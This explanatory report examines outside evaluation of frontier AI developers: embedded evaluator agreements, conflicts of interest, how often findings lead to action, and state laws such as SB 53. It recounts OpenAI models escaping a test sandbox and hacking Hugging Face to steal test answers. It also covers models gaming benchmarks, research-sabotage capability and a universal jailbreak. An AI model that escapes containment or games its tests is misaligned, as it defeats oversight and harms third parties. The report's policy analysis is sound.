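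Bot Mutiny reports that METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Outsiders can use that estimate, but they have to trust METR's judgement much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's. That is an improvement if METR is more independent than Anthropic and at least as competent.

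### Access without evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, thinks this kind of trust is a poor basis for safety standards. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to the terms "verifying" and "auditing" because so little is settled. Financial auditors check accounts against rules that the whole profession knows, but AI developers don't make standard claims about losing control of their models. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training has made it safer or taught it to game the benchmark.

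Evaluation methods are not yet settled, so two good evaluators could look at the same internal data and disagree. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic allowed several plausible interpretations. Other researchers would need to see the data to judge which evaluator was right. If the methods were settled, a short verdict from a trusted evaluator might be enough, as an auditor's signature usually is.

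The think tank Brookings made a similar point in the title of its article *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), and asked how to make sure the new access produces useful results. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, gave part of an answer at a conference in October, when she said that reviewers need expertise that suits the system and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. She also warned that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss what its harness adds.

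The objection to publishing more is that some of the evidence is dangerous or valuable. A detailed account of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research would help any company trying to do the same, and faster research is one of the concerns METR was there to examine. Often the only alternative to a confidential review by a few outsiders is no outside review at all.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

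In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same on September 12. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies also pledged to work with independent evaluators.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to those promises. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. METR may publish what it finds. Anthropic has no veto and can require redactions only within categories of sensitive information that the two sides defined beforehand.

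Anthropic also decides whether something belongs in one of those categories, so their effect depends on how narrowly it reads them. The heavily redacted November assessment doesn't show how narrowly that is, because it came under a broader rule that let Anthropic remove any non-public information. The reviewers of the misalignment section of the August report had accepted a full veto. Anthropic was therefore working with outsiders on at least three sets of terms that autumn, and a reader has to look up which applied. Anthropic also works with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

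OpenAI announced its programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The programme has four assessors, each with an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | A notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
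| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and later its monitors | It sets its own priorities, but within that one training run |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | It can't publish results on models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

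Apollo has the largest announced team. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not answer. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo considers this right to describe the limits of its work essential.

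Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in the most detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, along with selected tests, many transcripts, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more, and Transluce will report which ones OpenAI refused. OpenAI also approves each staff member after screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

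If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, Transluce can complain to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The committee will get the unredacted report. This access matters most for unreleased models, because the public will learn nothing about them from Transluce. If Apollo is right that some of the worst dangers arise before release, the ban on publishing covers the models that justified moving evaluators inside.

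Suppose an evaluator works inside Larkfield on Apollo's terms, and an engineer tells her that the 98 percent figure came from an app with a filter. Under the rule about employees' remarks, she can't simply publish what he said, but she now knows which test log to open. If she has access to the log, she can establish the fact herself. If she doesn't, she can ask Larkfield to confirm it, and report a refusal. The rule does more damage when there is no log, for instance if a manager told staff in a meeting to stop testing early.

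Evaluators may not be free to talk to a developer's employees. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees can tell evaluators what they have missed.

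These terms fall well short of what Altman promised in September. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Mowshowitz called the four organisations good choices and was glad OpenAI had done this voluntarily, but thought the company seemed to be retreating from Altman's pledge. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

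### Who chooses, who pays and who can end it

Anthropic's stated criteria for an evaluator include independence, which rules out holding shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, although companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. Transluce isn't taking money from OpenAI for its pilot either, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the devices and desks. On payment, both are better placed than Enron's analysts, whose employers wanted fees from Enron.

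Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. Refusing that much money suggests some independence. But OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as a full outside check.

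An evaluator can depend on a developer without taking its money. METR needs access to do its job, and developers control that access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has there. Gyges considers the comparison with banking misleading because a bank can't remove a government supervisor, and even suspects that the proposal serves to avoid real oversight.

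METR's record so far is the best evidence against the charge that it will go easy on Anthropic to keep its access. In May 2026 METR publicly concluded that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported a finding of very low risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave it more access than any outsider had before. In November METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence. However, METR has also tended to agree with Anthropic that the overall risk was low. Nobody knows how Anthropic would react to a report that its newest model was too dangerous to use, or whether an evaluator would hesitate to write one.

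Anthropic seems to accept that companies shouldn't run the system of embedded evaluators alone. It has promised a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support them, including their funding, access and independence.

### A close-knit community

Evaluators and the people they evaluate often know each other well. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. An Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works out of Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that many of these ties would disqualify an accountant, who generally can't audit people she has lived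 with or dated.

According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives see the existing evaluators as too closely tied to the leading companies. Critics have also singled out people at METR and elsewhere for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. These complaints differ because an evaluator with close friends at Anthropic might be too gentle with the company, while one convinced that AI threatens humanity might be too harsh.

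A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended, and METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well suited to evaluating its models. This is a reasonable defence of any one appointment, since an evaluator who has never trained a large model may not know where to look. But it doesn't help much if the evaluators all miss the same problems, which could happen if they trained at the developers and take the same things for granted. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which may at least slow the movement of staff between developers and evaluators.

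Many prominent evaluators also share funders with policy groups that campaign for governments to rely on evaluations, as Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was a current model. The policy groups are in effect arguing for the evaluators' future income. Leicht doesn't accuse anyone of dishonesty and praises the technical work, but expects opponents of regulation to use the connection. The complaints that Curi reports suggest they have begun to do so.

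### Frightening findings and awkward ones

Leicht also thinks evaluators have an incentive to produce dramatic results, because journalists and readers pay attention when a new model can do something frightening. The headline is nearly the same whether the model does it in 1 percent or 50 percent of tests, even though the difference matters a great deal for safety.

Developers can also benefit when an outside group reports that a model can scheme or plan a cyberattack, because this implies that the model is powerful. A company that claims to be close to human-level AI may be happy to include the finding in its system card. Developers can encourage this kind of work by choosing who gets access and which results to feature.

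METR's recent work doesn't fit this description very well. For example, it roughly halved its estimate of GPT-5.4's abilities after reviewers read the transcripts. Several of its reviews also concluded that catastrophic risk was low, a finding unlikely to attract much attention. But METR is unusually well funded, and a smaller group that needs attention to win its next grant may find restraint harder.

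Evaluators' incentive to report dramatic findings and their need to keep access don't cancel out, because they affect different findings. A report that a model can do something alarming wins attention and may even please the developer, but an evaluator could lose its place inside the company for reporting that managers ignored a warning or that half the monitors were switched off. If both pressures are at work, outsiders will learn a lot about what models can do and much less about how the companies behave, which is largely what evaluators moved inside to find out.

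### Employees who will talk

Evaluators depend heavily on employees who are willing to tell them how a company behaves. On October 9, 2026, five weeks before it announced its embedded assessors, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

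The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that the company's statements about the dismissals might discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

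Outsiders can't tell which account is right, since that depends on what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. A company that lets evaluators in does need rules about confidential information, and an employee can break them with good intentions. But whoever was right in October, an OpenAI engineer who notices something wrong has reason to be cautious, because three colleagues lost their jobs and one of them connects losing his with what he told an evaluator. Most of the named employees in the study of corporate fraud by Dyck and colleagues also suffered at work for coming forward.

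OpenAI's list of approved employees tells the people on it that they may speak, which has some value after the dismissals, but it also means that no one else can raise a serious concern with Apollo without OpenAI finding out. During its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the evidence behind it. An evaluator who has to ask the company will hear only about whistleblowers the company knows about and is willing to mention.

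## Do developers and authorities act on what verifiers find?

Even if an evaluator finds a real problem and has the right to publish it, the developer and every official with power over the developer can still choose not to act. Action was the last of the five conditions for accountability, and in November 2026 four researchers published a count of how often findings lead to it.

### How often developers respond

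The count comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), from Harvard University's Belfer Center. Stephen Casper and three co-authors gathered 449 reports on frontier models, published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and looked for public evidence that anyone had acted on the findings.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
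| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings in those reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Adverse findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86.0%) |

A finding counted as adverse if it was an empirical result that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Fewer than a fifth of the evaluators' 1,120 findings met this definition, and the 86 percent is a share of those only.

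The remaining 25 findings, about one in seven, received an adequate response. A response counted as adequate only if the company documented a specific remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly connected it to the finding.

This definition is strict. A company that reads a report and fixes the flaw counts as not having responded if it says nothing publicly, or if it announces the fix without mentioning the evaluator. Developers sometimes have a good reason to keep quiet, since describing a repaired safeguard can help people attack it. If they had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57 percent. Nobody outside the companies knows the real figure, but it is probably higher than 14 percent.

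The count also leaves out some of the best examples of developers listening. Anthropic dealt with some of the problems in METR's 2025 review before METR published it. Anthropic's reversal over Fable 5's hidden safeguard began with people reading a system card and involved no evaluation. Developers also had only about three months to respond to the newest findings before the study came out.

It can be hard to tell whether a developer has responded to outside findings, as a case from February 2026 shows. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a review on LessWrong, covers the system card for an OpenAI programming model. The UK AI Security Institute had spent ten hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of getting a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. It found one that worked on 78 percent of a set of prohibited cybersecurity requests if an attacker could try each one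 up to 200 times. Participants in a separate competition found six complete jailbreaks and 14 partial ones, which OpenAI judged were no reason to delay the release. The reviewer presumed that OpenAI had patched these jailbreaks, but thought that finding so many meant there were a lot more.

OpenAI may well have fixed everything the testers showed it. A fix makes a model safer even if the developer doesn't disclose it, but it gives outsiders no reason to trust the model more. Customers can't tell whether the flaw is still there, and the evaluator doesn't know whether a second test would be worthwhile.

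Governments did little better. Casper and his co-authors documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19 percent, but only one case involved binding action. They blame this on a lack of formal procedures for responding to findings and following up on them. Regulators of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance already have such procedures.

### What California requires

SB 53 makes some of a developer's published promises enforceable. Its main duties apply to AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Each company must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and protects its models from theft or tampering. A company that changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, which should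 make silent revisions somewhat harder.

The company must also do what its framework says. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

Under this law, a catastrophic risk is the risk of an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) listed several exclusions in its analysis of the bill. A model that repeats dangerous information doesn't count if the information is already publicly available in much the same form, and a fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage.

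Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company the main duties cover, and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic. The LessWrong reviewer wrote that avoiding a fine of a few million dollars would not be worth delaying a release by even one day. The reviewer thought the law's main advantage was that "OpenAI appears to have broken the law" is much easier to explain to people than a dispute about a voluntary policy.

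SB 53 gives the attorney general no routine way to find violations. The advocacy group ARI predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. In the terms used for Congress, SB 53 relies on "fire alarms", or reports from others, and has no "patrol" to look for violations routinely. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have added a patrol through annual third-party audits, according to the law firm ZwillGen. It also included penalties calculated as a percentage of computing costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, and SB 53 left out both provisions.

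Suppose the security researcher who tested Tern complains to California about Larkfield's 98 percent figure. She can't sue, but if Larkfield earns more than $500 million a year, the attorney general could argue that the figure is misleading. He would have to connect it to a catastrophic risk or to a promise in Larkfield's framework. Larkfield would reply that the figure was accurate and that page 140 mentioned the filter. Its defense would be stronger if it had promised nothing specific about refusals.

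### Where outside checking is compulsory

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. New York's gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California's usually allows 15 days. Like California's, New York's law does not require an outside audit.

Illinois's SB 315, as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". They must also describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and test their safeguards. The audit covers whether a developer met the law's requirements, so an auditor could find that a company had fully followed a weak framework.

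The European Union's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is closer to requiring an outside test of the model itself. It calls for independent external evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when a developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The code also says that evaluators should have "appropriate" access, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. They add that evaluators often get little time and limited access and information. A developer that gave an evaluator a week with the model and no internal documents could probably argue that this access was "appropriate".

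### A watchdog reads a system card

SB 53 had been in force for about five weeks when a reader first accused a developer of breaking it. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the model in the LessWrong review. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) rates it "High" for cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model with that rating. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model was capable enough to warrant the rating. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's main tests, so OpenAI could not rule out that it was and gave the rating as a precaution.

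OpenAI's safety framework requires several protections for a model rated High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, focused on the requirement for misalignment safeguards when the company uses such a model internally on a large scale, in case the model deceives its overseers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The group saw no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before the release, and said the company had therefore broken its own framework and the law.

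OpenAI had already addressed the question in the card, writing that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and might suggest that every model rated High in cybersecurity needed the safeguards. It explained that it had meant a model needs them when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said the requirement didn't apply to GPT-5.3-Codex because the model had not shown such autonomy. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was confident it complied with SB 53.

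Nathan Calvin of Encode read the same documents and wrote that the clause didn't look ambiguous to him. The LessWrong reviewer agreed. Neither Encode nor the Midas Project was neutral, since OpenAI had subpoenaed both the year before and Encode had sponsored SB 53. But anyone could check their claims by comparing the card with the framework.

The critics also had an argument that holds even if OpenAI's reading is correct. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive measure of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its experts, including an internal safety group. The reviewer objected that if OpenAI can't rule out a high level of autonomy, it should assume the model has it, as OpenAI did for cybersecurity. The Midas Project added that an older and weaker OpenAI model already led the world on tests of how long a task a model can complete alone.

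The card gives some support to both sides. In OpenAI's tests on simulated computer networks, the model succeeded in 80 percent of the scenarios, up from about 53 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI described the result as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency". But improved autonomy may still fall short of the level OpenAI had in mind. Irregular, an outside security company, gave the model another set of long, multi-stage attacks, and it completed none of them.

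The card also reports that Apollo Research found the model better at sabotaging AI research than any it had tested before, although the model rarely acted deceptively. Apollo warned that this might weaken safety arguments that rely on models being incapable of sabotage. The finding makes the missing safeguards matter more, though it doesn't settle what the clause means.

When Fortune asked about the complaint, the attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has announced no finding since. After ten months, the public still doesn't know whether OpenAI broke the law or whether anyone with the power to decide has looked into it.

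The Midas Project did almost everything an outside verifier would need to do if transparency relied on only a few of them. It read the card within days, knew the framework well enough to see the conflict, and got a national magazine to report it. There was also a law, SB 53, that seemed to cover the problem. But OpenAI had itself disclosed the fact that made the complaint possible, and the reviewer worried that SB 53 punishes a company for making good promises and then being honest about not keeping them.

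### The Hugging Face attack

Five months later, in the week of July 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed a much worse problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had just released, and a stronger model that the public could not use had attacked Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills in a sealed-off environment. They escaped through a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers.

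No reader of a system card found this attack, and the public heard about it from OpenAI. SB 53 apparently didn't require the company to tell the state. The law generally gives companies 15 days to report that they lost control of a model if this caused injuries or damage, and 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and a stricter bill that Governor Newsom didn't sign, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the stricter one.

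Officials reacted anyway. In August a group of states, including Alabama, sent OpenAI a letter demanding transparency and accountability. On August 24, about a month after the disclosure, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation by early September and served a subpoena at the end of that month, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). His subpoena covers the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents involving OpenAI's models. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports from the same week that the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating OpenAI and other developers.

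Bonta may not need SB 53 to act. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico article, says that he signed a binding agreement with OpenAI in 2025 when he approved its restructuring. The agreement required OpenAI to accept security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews the safety of each model. Bonta also said he was watching whether AI companies follow the state's consumer protection, data security and privacy laws. Officials who want to act can often find an older law that applies, and Bonta also had an agreement he had negotiated himself.

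OpenAI also changed its position, from lobbying against SB 53 in 2025 to asking California to strengthen the law in August 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal to require "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation" for serious incidents. This would cover the stage at which the Hugging Face attack happened. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might be necessary but would also burden OpenAI's smaller competitors. OpenAI had made the same point a year earlier, when it was arguing for fewer state rules.

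OpenAI also said in August that its next model, Astra, had reached "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until its security improved. This is the clearest sign that a safety framework can restrain the company that wrote it.

But OpenAI had been much less clear in July. Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought that the unreleased model behind the attack already seemed to meet the definition of Critical. OpenAI says in its framework that it will halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. When Fortune asked whether the model had reached that level, OpenAI didn't answer directly and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. Johnston conceded that the definition left room for dispute, because it refers to flaws "of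 all severity levels" and the attack may not have involved the most severe kind. This was the second time in six months that whether OpenAI had kept a promise depended on how one interpreted its own wording.

### Did harm work faster than a complaint?

It seems so. Within about ten weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, two states had issued subpoenas and California had opened a formal investigation. But in the ten months since the Midas Project's complaint, no authority has publicly acted on it.

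Two cases can't establish a rule, though, and they differ in other ways. OpenAI admitted the attack but disputed the complaint, to which it had at least an arguable defence. The attack also had an identifiable victim, Hugging Face. The attorney general may have investigated the complaint in secret. If he had acted in February, he would have been using a new law, with no earlier decisions to guide him, to punish a company for misreading its own policy, and a cautious prosecutor might well wait for an easier first case.

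Still, outside readers are of little use if no one acts on their warnings until after an attack. Acting early matters more for the catastrophes that safety frameworks are supposed to prevent than for small harms, which officials can deal with as they appear.

Even an unsuccessful complaint like this one can put a developer's excuse on record, which makes it harder to use a different one later. OpenAI had defended itself in February by saying that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. That defence no longer seemed available in July, after models had reportedly attacked Hugging Face for days without human help, and Johnston could ask where the safeguards were now. Fortune reported the old dispute again alongside the new one.

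The attack doesn't prove that the Midas Project was right, because the complaint was about a different model and nobody outside OpenAI knows which safeguards were in place in July. Safeguards against misaligned models might have stopped the attack, or the models might have got round those too.

### Who has to prove what?

Some campaigners who want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence think outside evaluation makes this problem worse. A company goes ahead with a model unless evaluators find something alarming. The campaigners argue that this leaves the public to show that a model is dangerous, when the company should have to show that it is safe. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and the campaigners argue that a company whose research carries that risk should stop until it can prove the research is safe.

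Evaluators can't supply that proof. The UK AI Security Institute says that its tests are not comprehensive and that it doesn't aim to label any system safe. But a developer can still mention the tests in its system card, and many readers will take them as a good sign. The campaigners say that evaluations can only prevent harm if a law specifies what must happen after a bad result. They think the money and talent that went into evaluation should have gone into getting such a law passed.

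The Belfer study supports part of this. If only one of 211 adverse findings led to binding action, then evaluators have mostly worked without a law that requires anyone to act on their findings. The GPT-5.3-Codex card shows how much depends on who bears the burden of proof. OpenAI treated the model as dangerous on cybersecurity because it couldn't show otherwise. It was just as unable to measure the danger on autonomy, but there it didn't treat the model as dangerous and left critics to prove that the model had crossed the threshold.

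But evaluators did not create this burden. In most countries a company may sell a new product until a law stops it, and that would be true of AI models even if METR and Apollo had never existed. The objection therefore depends on what their funders and staff would otherwise have achieved. If they could have won a ban, the campaigners are right that evaluation was an expensive distraction. If not, everyone would just know less without the evaluations. The campaigners have given little evidence that a ban could have been won, and there is no way to test it now.

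Laws that put the burden on companies have also tended to build on weaker ones. American drug makers did not have to prove that new drugs work until 1962, when anger over thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, led Congress to strengthen a regulator that had existed for decades. Audit requirements also depend on existing expertise, since Illinois could hardly require an annual independent audit of AI developers if no organisation knew how to do one.

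*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, makes a similar case for SB 53. Governments that regulate AI too early may get stuck with rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies publish evidence that later laws can use. On this view, a finding can matter even if the developer never responds to it. The best sign that this happens is the 40 findings with some policy uptake. By that measure, evaluators have influenced policy slightly more often than they have obtained a documented remedy from a company.

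Singer and his co-authors say that SB 53 empowers government bodies to check what companies claim. This is more optimistic than ARI's view that the law has no systematic way to do so. Both can be right if the state has the power to check but nobody who does so routinely. Singer and his co-authors also say that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. The Hugging Face attack had just shown that companies might not have to.

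The report lists the new employers of several people who have changed jobs since working on it. One writer is now at Anthropic, another is at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports under SB 53, and an adviser is at OpenAI. The people who design the checks evidently belong to much the same small community as the people who carry them out, though this doesn't make the report's argument wrong.

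Laws are also slow to reflect what verifiers find. California vetoed one bill in 2024, passed a narrower one in 2025, and was hearing requests to strengthen it by the summer of 2026. In the same period, OpenAI went from o1 to GPT-5.6 Sol. A finding about GPT-5.3-Codex may improve a law that covers some future model, but it won't help anyone who relied on the safeguards in February 2026.

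## What would make a small group of verifiers more reliable?

Most proposals for better outside checks of AI developers are too new for anyone to know whether they work. But one central idea, that a company shouldn't hire its own auditor, has had a good test in another industry.

### Auditors who stopped working for the factory

In 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring plants that could pollute heavily to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator that tested a different arrangement.

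The existing system had plenty of formal safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who cheated could lose the right to work. Yet plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as $200. The three visits and laboratory tests required for a proper audit cost much more, so auditors presumably skipped some measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely looked at them.

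The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed an audit from a private firm. The researchers randomly chose half the plants in each region for new rules. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom they paid from a common pool at a flat rate that covered the cost of the measurements and left a modest profit. An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the readings, and auditors knew that any reading had a 20 percent chance of being repeated. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

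Under the old rules, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new rules made such false reports 80 percent less likely. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and were more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people.

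The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual variation in readings. The dirtiest plants reduced theirs the most. An honest report put them at the greatest risk, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to rely on a few verifiers. Each plant still had only one auditor, and the agency repeated only a fifth of the readings. But if the agency picked those readings independently at random, an auditor who faked ten would have had about an 89 percent chance of having at least one repeated (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89).

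The researchers introduced all the changes together, so they can't tell from the experiment which ones mattered. They have weaker evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped by itself. They also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher pay reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. A common pool without repeat checks might therefore achieve little.

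### What would carry over to AI developers

The common pool is the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay a levy into it, and someone else could decide which evaluators to fund. But METR already takes no payment from developers for its risk assessments, though it still depends on them for access. Having someone else assign evaluators would help more with that dependence than a common pool would, because a developer couldn't replace an evaluator after a harsh report.

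Random assignment requires many evaluators who can do the same job. Few organisations can examine a frontier model, and they specialise, so a random draw might send a biosecurity group to inspect the monitoring of AI agents. The shortage may get worse if audits become mandatory, which California and dozens of countries want, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A regulator could instead pick from a short list of specialists for each subject. That would be less random, but the developer still wouldn't choose its own evaluator.

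Developers would have a serious objection to either method because they would have to show their most valuable secrets to people they did not choose. A plant in Gujarat risked much less when it let a stranger measure its waste water.

Repeat checks would carry over well to claims such as refusal rates, which can be measured again much like pollution readings. A second evaluator who repeated Larkfield's test of Tern through the direct connection would get a refusal rate of about 70 percent instead of 98. But two honest evaluators can disagree about whether the expected harm from misalignment is low, so a different answer wouldn't show that the first evaluator had been careless. Evaluators also write few reports. If an evaluator produced three a year and each had a 20 percent chance of being repeated, there would be about a 51 percent chance that none were repeated that year (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).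 It would be better to repeat a random fifth of the findings in every report.

The regulator may be the hardest part of Gujarat's system to copy. It could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and it punished violations surprisingly often when it had evidence of them, so plants had good reason to clean up once the evidence became reliable. Frontier developers have much less reason to change, because the penalty they face under SB 53 is at most $1 million.

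Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, but the conflict of interest also exists outside Gujarat. They cite a comparison of credit ratings from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business to lose. They also wrote that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. After Enron, three former heads of the SEC urged Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not.

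### Who picks the evaluator?

In 2026 several groups proposed rules for checking AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four "AI Assurance Levels", which would show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole company.

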